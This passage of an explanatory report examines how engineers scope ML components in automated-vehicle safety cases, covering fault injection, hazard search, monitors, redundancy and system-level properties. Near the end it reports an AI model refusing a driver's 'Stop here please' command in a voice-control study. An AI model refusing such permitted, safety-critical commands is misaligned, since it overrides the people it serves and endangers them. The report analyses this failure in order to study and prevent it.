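Preparing such tests takes time, which may be one reason teams run too few of them. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write the test scenarios, and estimate that this reduces preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. For 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault, the total falls from 440 hours to about 203, of which the runs themselves take 200. The generated tests reproduced the order of the manoeuvres but not the exact completion rates. With 10 per cent of images dropped, the car completed 62 per cent of the generated overtaking tests and 55 per cent of the hand-made ones.

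Researchers can also measure how often an error passes from one component to the next. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers injected errors into two detection modules and recorded when the software failed to locate an object. They chose error rates, such as 40 to 60 per cent for one module, to approximate detection in bad weather, and repeated each scenario thirty times. A team could use such measurements instead of guesses like the 5 per cent in the map calculation, though rates for bad weather won't apply in clear weather.

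### Searching for hazardous behaviour

Fault injection tests the errors that somebody thought of. A search algorithm can look for others by trying many combinations of driving situations and wrong outputs and concentrating on those that nearly cause an accident.

Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. Their method, MLCSHE, searches for the *hazard boundary* between component behaviour that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate and behaviour that leads to a hazard. They tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Seven variables described the situation, such as the weather and the curve of the road. Another 22 described up to two false obstacle tracks that the algorithm substituted for the detector's output. A run was unsafe if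 the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

The algorithm evolved two populations side by side, one of situations and one of detector outputs, and scored each member by how it performed in combination with members of the other. Similar inputs can have different outcomes, so Sharifi and colleagues defined the boundary as the area where about 10 per cent of similar cases are unsafe. In ten repeated searches of 1,300 simulations each, MLCSHE found an average of 57.5 distinct cases near the boundary at one intermediate setting, while a standard genetic algorithm found 18.8 and random search found 0.5. At the strictest setting, none of the three methods found any. The experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

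The boundary describes what the rest of the vehicle can tolerate from any detector, because the algorithm replaced the detector's output. A team could keep using the boundary after retraining the detector, but would have to repeat the search after changing the planner. For item scope, a single unsafe case is enough to show that the arrow from the detector matters for safety, even if nobody can explain the case.

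*SafePlanner* (2026), a more recent study, describes a search for dangerous decisions in the planning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese driving system. The researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations from the software and combined them with 32 types of behaviour by other road users. They found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, about one for every 40 tests, and sorted them into 15 categories. A crash does not have to start with bad data, so a team shouldn't automatically blame perception when a planner does something dangerous.

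The tests covered 84 per cent of the planner's functions but only 63 per cent of the decision branches in its code. A data supplier that matters only in an untested branch would therefore have appeared harmless. A search can justify adding an arrow to the diagram when it finds a hazard, but failing to find one is a weak reason to remove an arrow.

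## Can a monitor or a partition take an ML component out of scope?

Tracing marked 13 of the driverless taxi's 14 components as safety-related once the music player shared a processor with the detector. Teams usually try to shorten such a list, or at least spend less effort on the parts that are hardest to assure, by using a partition or a monitor. A *partition* separates components so that a fault in one cannot spread to another. A *monitor* is a simpler component that checks or limits the output of a more complex one and takes over its safety requirement. A partition can remove the music player from the list. Neither method normally removes the detector, although a good monitor can greatly reduce what the team has to prove about it in the safety case.

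### What a partition separates

ISO 26262 requires developers to build all software components that share a control unit to the highest ASIL among them, unless there is *freedom from interference*. This means that no failure spreads from one element to another in a way that could violate a safety requirement. Without it, a music player that shares a control unit with an ASIL B detector would also need ASIL B development. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* lists three protections that establish freedom from interference. A memory protection unit stops software in one partition from reading or writing another's memory. A central watchdog preserves the order and running time of tasks. End-to-end protection secures messages between control units against interference from the software they pass through.

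*Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) quotes the faults that engineers should consider under ISO 26262. The memory faults are corrupted content and access to memory that belongs to another element. The timing faults include blocked execution, deadlocks (tasks that wait for each other forever) and wrongly allocated computing time. These are the ways a music player could disturb a detector, so a team that rules them all out can delete the arrow between the two.

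That is harder on the central computers typical of automated vehicles. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) reports that partitions created by software still share caches, data connections and memory. The timing of one partition can therefore depend on the others. For example, a busy music player could delay the detector without accessing its data.

A partition can only protect the delivery of data from the tracker to the planner. It cannot remove the connection, because the planner needs the data. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on E2E*, from an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, describes end-to-end protection as safe transmission over a path that is not safety-related. The sender typically adds a checksum and a counter, which the receiver uses to detect damaged, missing or repeated messages. The network equipment in between then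 needs much less analysis. But if the tracker places a pedestrian three metres too far to the left, the sender computes a correct checksum for the wrong position. The message arrives intact and on time, and the planner steers around the wrong position.

Freedom from interference therefore lets a QM component run beside an ASIL B component, but it doesn't justify a QM rating for a component that supplies the ASIL B component with data. In their account of BMW's system, Werling and colleagues similarly say that technical measures can often remove the shared causes of hardware and software faults but can only reduce the shared causes of poor performance. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, and partitioning the software doesn't prevent either effect.

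### Moving the requirement to a monitor

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) makes the strongest claim for monitors. It treats an ML component as not safety-related if a sufficiently independent monitor outside the component detects dangerous situations and then stops the component or substitutes a safe value. To establish that independence, engineers have to analyse common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both, and cascading failures, in which the failure of one makes the other fail, and remove their causes. The monitor then takes over the SIL or ASIL that the ML component would have had.

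A monitor is attractive because it can be simple enough to assure by conventional means. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, note that nuclear power plants use protection systems in the same way. In their example, they keep machine learning out of the monitor because the monitor needs more assurance than the component it checks.

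Werling and colleagues describe a case where this works well. If a lane-keeping system suddenly steers hard out of the lane, the driver cannot hold the car even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing this is an ASIL D requirement. A limiter that caps the steering force can meet the requirement without any perception software. The lane detector may still let the car drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can correct that, and the remaining hazard is usually rated QM. The developer can road-test the detector against a target such as one failure in 1,000 hours.

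The lane detector avoids ASIL D because the limiter and the driver together protect against its possible errors. Without the driver, nothing protects against the gentle drift, so the detector needs a safety requirement again.

### A neural estimator of battery charge

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies a monitor to a data supplier unrelated to perception. The supplier is a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity, from voltage, current and temperature. Conventional methods count the charge that flows in and out, read the voltage at rest and model the chemistry. The network acts as a sensor for the battery management system, which needs the estimate to prevent overcharging and deep discharge.

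A conventional monitor alongside the network reads voltage and temperature. It can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which an overheating cell produces more and more heat and may catch fire.

Morikawa and Matsubara assume that the monitor in this architecture can intervene in *every* failure mode of the complex component. Skoglund and colleagues make this an explicit condition, without which the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their battery monitor handles only some failure modes, so the network keeps some of the requirements. To divide the work between the monitor and the network, their study starts from four ways ISO 26262 expects sensors to fail.

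| Failure mode | Example | Conventional measures, open to the monitor | What stays with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | The estimate is 130% | Plausibility checks | Detecting and handling invalid inputs |
| Offset | The estimate is always 15 points too low | Comparing or correlating sensors, plausibility checks | Tests against expected outputs |
| Stuck at a valid value | The estimate stays at 60% while the battery charges | Comparing redundant inputs or models | Tests against expected outputs, checks during operation |
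| Oscillation | The estimate jumps between 55% and 65% | Correlating sensors | Checks during operation |

Every row includes some work on the network. Its developers also have to show that the training data are good enough and remain valid as conditions change. Work on the network follows ISO/PAS 8800 and work on the monitor follows ISO 26262, so the boundary between the two determines which standard applies to each part of the item.

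A monitor designed to prevent one hazard may also not prevent another. Suppose the network reports 40 per cent charge when the battery is at 20 per cent. Voltage and temperature are normal, so the monitor does not block the estimate, and the battery is in no danger of overheating. But the car may lose power on a motorway much sooner than the driver expects.

The study discusses the fire hazard in two passages. One warns that inaccurate estimates can lead to overcharging, and the other links estimates that are too low to the most severe hazard, gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. The passages are consistent, but the paper does not explain that a low estimate, though cautious while the car is driving, can cause overcharging when the car is plugged in. If the battery is 90 per cent full and the network reports 75, a charger that relies on the estimate will try to add another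 25 points and overfill it. An estimate that is too high only ends the charge early.

### The fault-injection experiment

Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network responds to faulty inputs. They used an existing trained network and measurements from one type of lithium-ion cell at 25 degrees. The network reads 300 time steps for each estimate. Each reading has 64 bits, and in each test the researchers fixed one bit of one of the three inputs at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge. They skipped the first two bits because fixing those might have crashed the program. This left 372 cases (62 bits × 3 inputs × 2 values).

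Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. The size of the disturbance did not reliably predict its effect. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature readings most of all, yet it changed the estimates least. The effect also depended on the battery's charge. With bits fixed at 1, voltage faults caused the largest errors below about 44 per cent charge, and current faults did so above about 73 per cent.

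A simple range check would catch some of these faults but not others. The network's inputs normally lie between 0 and 1. If one particular bit is stuck at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which is out of range, but if the same bit is stuck at 0, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which is within range.

The results are stronger evidence of the network's general sensitivity than of the fire hazard. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction, so the figures don't separate the dangerous low estimates from the high ones. The data also cover only discharging, whereas overcharging happens on the charger, though they expect the results to be illustrative for charging too. The experiment is evidence that the network needs protection, but it doesn't show that this monitor provides it, because they left the monitor's evaluation to future work.

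The complex component and the monitor could also fail from a shared cause, because in the general form of the architecture both receive the same input signals. If one voltage sensor serves both and sticks at a low value, the network may underestimate the charge while the monitor reads a safe voltage. The temperature would still reveal the fault, but perhaps only once the battery was already too hot. A second voltage sensor would remove this weakness, and the item scope would then have to include that sensor.

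### Monitors that share the detector's errors

The battery is a favourable case because simple instruments can measure the signs of danger and the charger can just stop, whereas no simple instrument measures whether a pedestrian is ahead of a vehicle. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), from Intel Labs, points out that the safety channels that usually check a vehicle's main functions also rely on input from a perception system. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a monitor that enforces safe distances checks the plan as if the pedestrian were not there and approves it.

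Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor for an ML component:

- An *environment* monitor looks for conditions in which the component is known to perform badly, such as poor light.
- A *health* monitor looks for signs of trouble in the component itself, for example an answer that changes when the image changes slightly.
- A *behaviour* monitor compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits.

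A photocell that detects poor light shares very little with the detector, but it doesn't show whether the detector has missed anybody. A behaviour monitor checks something closer to the actual error, but it doesn't catch errors that stay within its limits, such as a pedestrian reported at 30 metres instead of 20.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that reads the output of a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The detector was required to classify any pedestrian it reported within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, it failed this requirement in 31 without giving any sign. The monitor flagged 29 of the 31. With so few failures, the true share that the monitor would flag could be anywhere from about 79 to 99 per cent.

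In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can apply that rule because it records which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need a second source of information.

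That source must also make different mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives evidence that the errors of simple neural networks reading the same sensor are too strongly correlated, and warns against assuming independence even with different data sources. Different sensors can also share physical causes of error. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list miscalibration as a cause of faults in cameras, lidar and radar. If a camera and a lidar share a bracket and a knock turns it by one degree, both will place a pedestrian 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres to the side, and a monitor that compares the two will not detect the error.

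Retraining an ML component can make an unchanged monitor less effective. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with an ML controller and a separate safety monitor. Improving the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and further training could even make the controller safer but the vehicle less safe. For example, suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 90, so 10 get through. Training then removes 82 of the errors that the monitor would have caught, but introduces 2 new ones that it misses. The controller now makes only 20 dangerous errors, but 12 of them get through. A team that had declared the controller out of scope would have no reason to retest the monitor after each training run.

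### When the only response is to stop

Blocking a battery estimate and ending the charge is inconvenient, but a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a traffic lane can be a hazard to others. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous monitors among the things that can undermine a safety argument, because they may cause unsafe behaviour in the wider system.

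Even a justified stop can fail. Werling and colleagues describe a system that brakes the car to a standstill when it detects a failure of the steering control, but if a slippery road caused the failure, the car can't brake properly either. For reasons like these, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) argues that highly automated vehicles must be able to keep operating safely after a failure. Its design takes a vote among several different AI perception pipelines and adds a second monitor for unfamiliar objects.

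Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many needless stops. Yang and Wang's monitor raised none in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car stops needlessly about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 500 taxis that each drive 15 hours a day makes about 270 such stops a day. Comparing two separate perception systems has the same drawback. According to *The Safety Shell* (2023), the systems often differ in ways that don't matter, and each difference can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle.

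*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of this trade-off. *Safety gain* is the improvement over the unmonitored system, *availability cost* is the performance lost when the monitor intervenes, and *residual hazard* is the danger that remains compared with a perfect model. Residual hazard is the one that matters for item scope, because unless it is negligible, the ML component can still cause harm despite the monitor and is still safety-related.

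Better monitors can improve the trade-off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports a monitor that increased safety more than other recent monitors on the same driving data, while the vehicle could still complete its task. It also identified operating conditions in which the perception component performs reliably. The accompanying assurance case links evidence about the ML component to the safety of the whole system, so the component is still part of the argument.

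### What redundancy can and cannot relieve

The strongest argument for these architectures is that they reduce the testing needed, as in the pedestrian example with three sensors. Werling and colleagues also consider a traffic jam in which the car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped between two lanes. Their system is allowed to fail to avoid a collision in at most 5 of 10 million such encounters. Showing this for a single perception system would take about two million encounters without a failure, which is not feasible. They instead use the same two-out-of-three vote, with separate camera, lidar and radar channels that can each request an emergency stop.

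If the three channels are equally good and fail independently, each can fail in about 4 of 10,000 encounters, and roughly 2,450 encounters without a failure are enough to support that figure. But if 1 per cent of one channel's failures also affected a second channel, the rate of these shared failures alone would be eight times the limit.

In BMW's worked example, whose numbers are only illustrative, the simulated injury rate was about ten times the total budget. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the stopped vehicle later and the car needed more room to brake. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, without changing the sensors.

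All three channels keep the ASIL B of the requirement they share, even though they are redundant. ISO 26262 allows a lower rating for redundant elements only if each meets the original requirement by itself, and no single channel is reliable enough for that. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard, since the vote also prevents a software error in one channel from affecting how the car reacts.

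For this hazard, the design places no safety requirement on the Comfort Channel, the software that normally drives the car. The emergency channels act only if the Comfort Channel does not respond sufficiently, and the risk calculation does not rely on its braking. This is as close as a monitor comes to taking an ML component out of scope, and it works because the stopped vehicle is there whatever the Comfort Channel does. But if the Comfort Channel steers the car towards a lorry, its errors determine how often the emergency channels have to act. Ten times as many such errors would mean about ten times as many collisions, even if the emergency channels worked as well as before.

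## Which properties of the whole system belong in scope?

The collision rate of BMW's system is an *emergent property*, a property of the whole system that no single component has. A list of components omits such properties, so an item scope has to name them separately.

Systems without machine learning can also have emergent properties. For example, a car with no ML component can still brake too late. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) separate the risks of having many connected components from the risks of opaque neural networks.

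### Reaction time

Suppose a taxi is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps into the road. The delays below are invented.

| Stage | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes and sends an image | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Pre-processing | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| Detector | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| The tracker waits for two more images | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Planner | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
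| Brake controller | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| The brakes build up pressure | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Total | 650 ms | 9.0 m |

If the taxi then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 12.1 metres to stop, for a total of 21.1 metres. It would stop 0.9 metres short of a pedestrian 22 metres ahead.

The sum leaves out the time that data spend waiting between stages, which no component's specification would include. Data that arrive just after a stage has begun a cycle must wait for the next one. If the detector and the planner each start a cycle every 100 milliseconds and the controller every 20, the three waits add 220 milliseconds in the worst case. The taxi then travels 3.1 metres further before it brakes, and it hits the pedestrian at about 21 kilometres an hour even though every component has kept to its own time limit.

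The scope statement should therefore list the total reaction time, set a limit for it and name somebody responsible for meeting that limit. Engineers can measure the time from the first image of the pedestrian to the rise in brake pressure, paying most attention to the slowest runs. Without a named person, the total can easily end up being nobody's responsibility, because some of the steps fall under ISO 26262 and others under ISO/PAS 8800. Skoglund and colleagues explain that conventional pre-processing stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

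The ODD-checking software in the hands-off example by Abbaspour and colleagues has a similar hidden delay. It computes a confidence score at least five times a second and must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the score falls below 0.80. Conditions that worsen just after one computation can go unnoticed for up to 200 milliseconds, so the request may come up to 300 milliseconds after they worsen. The driver's reaction time adds to this delay.

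### Agreement between sensors

Two sensors can each meet their specifications and still disagree too much to be useful together. Suppose a camera and a radar are each accurate to within one metre, and the tracker treats two detections as the same object if they are at most 1.5 metres apart. If the camera places a cyclist 0.9 metres too far left and the radar places the same cyclist 0.9 metres too far right, the tracker reports two cyclists.

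Clock errors can cause the same problem. If the radar's timestamps are 100 milliseconds off, a car approaching at a relative speed of 100 kilometres an hour appears in two places 2.8 metres apart. The scope therefore needs limits on each sensor's error, the disagreement between sensors, and the difference between their clocks. Engineers can test these limits by shifting one sensor's data and checking whether the system detects the shift.

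Abbaspour and colleagues include such a cross-check. Their software inspects the camera and GPS every ten minutes and tolerates a GPS drift of up to 10 metres. It must also compare the car's estimated position with the map and react to a drift of more than 3 metres within 30 seconds, which the periodic inspection could miss. It reacts by alerting the driver and slowing the car to 10 kilometres an hour or less. This makes sense for a positioning module considered alone, but the hands-off feature is meant for roads such as divided highways, where a car moving at that speed endangers the traffic behind it.

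### Feedback between planner and perception

The planner acts on the output of perception, and its actions change what the sensors record. Suppose a detector estimates distance from the height at which a pedestrian's feet appear in the image, using a camera 1.4 metres above the road. Hard braking tips the car forward by one degree. If the software does not correct for the tilt, the detector estimates that a pedestrian 30 metres away is about 48 metres away. The planner then eases off the brakes, the nose rises, the estimated distance falls, and the planner brakes again. The car takes longer to stop than separate tests of the detector and planner would predict.

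Tests on recorded images cannot reveal this loop, because a recording stays the same whatever the planner does. Engineers need a simulator or a test track where braking moves the camera. They can then measure the added stopping distance, or count how often the brake command reverses during one stop.

The planner also determines how much warning perception can give. Nolte and colleagues consider a hypothetical pedestrian who is about to step out from between two parked vehicles. Even a detector that recognises everybody in view will find this person too late if the car is going too fast. To avoid this, perception has to mark the areas it cannot see into, which requires training data with such areas labelled, and the planner has to keep the car able to respond to people who may be hidden there.

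### A fleet with the same software

In a hypothetical fleet of 500 taxis, each taxi stops in a traffic lane for 15 minutes once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are unrelated, usually no taxi is stopped at any given moment, and two are rarely stopped at once. If a mobile network outage instead halts the whole fleet for 15 minutes once every 1,000 hours, each taxi has the same record, but all 500 block the streets at the same time.

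A per-vehicle failure rate does not distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones. Shared software, like a shared network, can make many cars fail together. A flawed update can give every car the same blind spot overnight, whereas human drivers mostly make different mistakes at different times. The scope could include a limit on how many vehicles may be stopped in one district at the same time.

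Koopman and Widen cite mass strandings of robotaxis and suggest a rule that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another has just got stuck. A robotaxi can follow this rule only if it receives data about the others, so the item must include a fleet server and its data link.

### Properties of the ML component

Robustness, generalisation and calibrated confidence also affect safety, but engineers can measure them on an ML component by itself. ISO calls such qualities "safety-related properties" in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). They are a subset of the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, a standard for AI terms. According to the abstract of ISO/PAS 8800, developers can use these properties to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk.

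The document discusses the properties in one annex and typical performance metrics in another. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance rather than requirements. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to write detailed requirements that would guarantee low risk. Each team therefore has to choose which properties matter for its component and set the limits. The engineering-software company Ansys lists generalisation, robustness and explainability among the properties to consider. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so it may change soon.

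Standards differ in which system properties they cover. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska (2026) compares them on generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Pavlitska marks ISO 26262 as covering none of the five and ISO/PAS 8800 as covering several, including generalisation and efficiency. Efficiency has the most direct link to reaction time, since a larger network may be more accurate but slower.

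The limits in the next table come from the ODD-checking example by Abbaspour and colleagues, who list the 2 per cent limit under bias and fairness.

| Property | Meaning | How to measure it | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Small disturbances of the input barely change the result | Add noise, blur or position errors to test data | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of 5 metres, camera noise or moderately bad weather |
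| Generalisation | The component works in situations that were not in its training data | Test it on places and weather kept out of training | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads |
| Reliability | Performance stays consistent over time | Run it for long periods by day and night | At least 99% correct, and at most one false classification in ten hours |
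| Calibrated confidence | The stated confidence matches the share of correct results | Group results by confidence and count how many are correct | None |

A numerical limit can leave open how errors may be spread over time. A car that wrongly identified its road as a motorway for six uninterrupted minutes in ten hours would be wrong one per cent of the time, and could satisfy both reliability limits. A limit on how long an error may last would exclude this.

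Calibration has a standard measure, the expected calibration error. Engineers sort N results into groups by confidence, where group b has n_b results, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|.

A detector might make 8,000 detections with about 95 per cent confidence, of which 90 per cent are correct, and 2,000 with about 60 per cent confidence, of which 70 per cent are correct. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of detections, is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points. This average counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but overconfidence is usually more dangerous, so a safety case should report the two separately.

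The missing limit in the table's last row is a weakness of the example. The car requests a safe state when confidence falls below 0.80, but none of the nine requirements covers calibration of the confidence score. If the software is right only 60 per cent of the time when it reports 0.80, the threshold offers much less protection than it seems to. Abbaspour and colleagues do describe their list as a proof of concept to which other requirements could be added.

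Good scores for a component also do not guarantee a safe vehicle. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 99 per cent of images. If the misses are random, it rarely misses the same person twice in a row, and the tracker can bridge the gap. But the score would also be 99 per cent if the detector consistently missed one pedestrian in a hundred because it never learned to recognise their clothes, and the car may not react to that person at all. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow whom a network may not recognise as a person, because its training data contained too few people in yellow.

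ISO/PAS 8800 places hazard and risk analysis outside its scope. As Werling and colleagues point out, it assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. They add that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. Nolte and colleagues also identify this missing step and note that researchers are still working out which measures of safety to use for the vehicle as a whole.

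### Safety without a human driver

Some properties of the whole system concern the vehicle's effect on other people rather than its technology. Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions of hazard and risk leave these out because a human driver used to handle them. A driver copes with unforeseen situations, stays within the vehicle's limits, makes room for others and obeys the law.

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station because it cannot determine what to do may be working as designed, and it has not hit anyone. An analyst using the ISO 26262 definitions of hazard and harm could find nothing to record. ISO 21448 would not help much because, in Koopman and Widen's reading, it is still based on the assumption that losses mostly come from crashes. They propose new definitions.

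| Term | Existing definition | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | In UL 4600, harm to people or animals, or damage to property or the environment | Also damage to the system itself and negative effects on society |
| Risk | The probability of harm or loss, combined with its severity | The probability of a loss *or a pattern of losses*, combined with how much the consequences matter to those affected |
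| Acceptable | In UL 4600, good enough to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case | Meets all safety constraints |
| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment | An argument that a system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints |

A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A maximum total risk can be one such constraint, but keeping total risk low does not make up for violating another constraint. The proposed definition of a safety case deliberately omits the "given environment", so enforcing the operational design domain (ODD) becomes part of the argument.

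Koopman and Widen use a hypothetical case in which road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 15 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 30. This shifts risk onto people outside the vehicles, which a constraint on risk transfer would rule out. A constraint on obeying the law would likewise rule out rolling through stop signs, even if a study found that doing so prevented rear-end collisions.

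In the slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) compares "absence of unreasonable risk", the automotive definition of safety, to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want food that is edible. Koopman also hypothesises that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International before a trade fair in May 2025, Koopman said that a lower net risk than human driving is only the starting point for safety. In Koopman's view, developers should reach acceptable levels of net risk, risk transfer, negligent driving, specific dangerous behaviours, and conformity with law and social norms before optimising for anything else.

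### Is the wider definition workable?

A safety engineer could reply that a case with so many constraints would never be finished. Some constraints are also impossible to check before launch. If human drivers seriously injure one pedestrian every 10 million kilometres, an equally safe fleet would injure an average of two in 20 million kilometres, but by chance it would injure four or more about one time in seven. Four injuries would therefore be weak evidence that the risk to pedestrians had doubled. Koopman acknowledged in the interview that such concerns tend to be invisible while fleets are small.

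Koopman and Widen partly concede the objection, writing that analysing every hazard in the surrounding traffic system is typically beyond the resources of a vehicle's safety team, and that ISO 26262 might appropriately keep narrower terms. They propose turning outside effects into rules for the vehicle's behaviour. For example, a robotaxi could be required to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the robotaxi's software estimates. A team can test that rule without modelling the city's fire service.

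The other objection is that these are policy questions. An engineering team has no mandate to decide how long a fire engine may be delayed to avoid a minor scrape, and UL 4600 leaves legal and ethical questions out of its scope. Koopman (2024) asks how a design team could assign a consequence to blocking a fire truck, and notes that rules and regulations help. But setting a limit and showing that a vehicle meets it are separate tasks. A city can decide how quickly a robotaxi must clear the way, but it needs evidence from the developer that the taxi does so.

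It is reasonable to include an effect if the developer can influence it through the vehicle or its operation and somebody can test the result. Making way for a fire engine meets both conditions. Koopman and Widen also worry that robotaxis may draw passengers away from safer public transport, but that effect mostly does not meet these conditions, and a transport authority is better placed to deal with it. The list of constraints, like a list of parts, can be incomplete. If nobody consults the fire service, the list will omit its constraint, and the scope will omit the microphones that the car needs to detect a siren.

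Koopman and Widen also considered keeping the old terms and interpreting them more broadly. They rejected this because companies that mainly want to comply have an incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. This is a good argument for writing the constraints into the item scope, whether or not the standards change their definitions.

### Language models in the control chain

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examine large language models that let a driver control a car by talking to it. They argue that current standards do not fully cover two of the properties that matter for this use, latency (delay) and value alignment (conformity with human intentions).

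They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which speech recognition software transcribes the driver's words, a language model picks a command script, and the script operates the vehicle. For each of four models, a speaker read 30 commands aloud to a laptop, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. The distances below are for a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Model | Average delay | Distance | Longest delay | Distance |
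|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 25 m | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 43 m | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 51 m | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17.5 s | Over 240 m | 105 s | 1.5 km |

Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models which reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their conclusion rests on one preview model and an abandoned test of another, and newer models have since replaced all four in the table. Their breakdown of the delay is a more lasting result. Speech recognition alone averaged 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, so the car would travel at least 16 metres before reacting even if the language model answered instantly. A three-second delay is harmless when the command is "park near the exit" but not when it is "stop".

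Some failures arose only from the combination of components. In one run, the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech recogniser passed on empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a lane change to the left. In another, the recogniser turned an English request into Welsh, and the language model issued a command anyway. Testing the language model with clean text would have missed both failures. Because each model received its own live recording, the results are a poor basis for ranking them. Feakins and colleagues present the results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

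ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and the intent people expect of the system. Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections on it in the standard. In the final draft, the annex section on "alignment of intention" takes up about a page. The suggested measures include adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and reward modelling (training the model on judgments of its answers). A carmaker that buys a finished model doesn't control its data or training, so the supplier will usually have to do the reward modelling.

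The clearest alignment failure came when the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Engineers cannot judge the model's tendency to refuse without knowing what the model is connected to, because a refusal that may be a safeguard in a chatbot is a hazard when it prevents a car from stopping. They can measure this tendency without settling what human values are, by counting how often the model refuses commands that the car must always obey, across many phrasings and after every model update. They could also have a fixed rule handle "stop" instead of the language model. The simple keyword rule that Feakins and colleagues used for comparison chose the right script for that command, although such a rule still depends on the speech recogniser to recognise the word.

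## How does an ML component receive its safety requirements?

To set safety requirements for an ML component such as a pedestrian detector, engineers work out how it could contribute to a crash and give it a share of the vehicle's safety requirements. This step is called *allocation*. It is needed because engineers can't tell how accurate the detector has to be from a limit for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum reaction time or crash rate. Without allocation, a component can be listed as safety-related without anyone having to prove anything about it.

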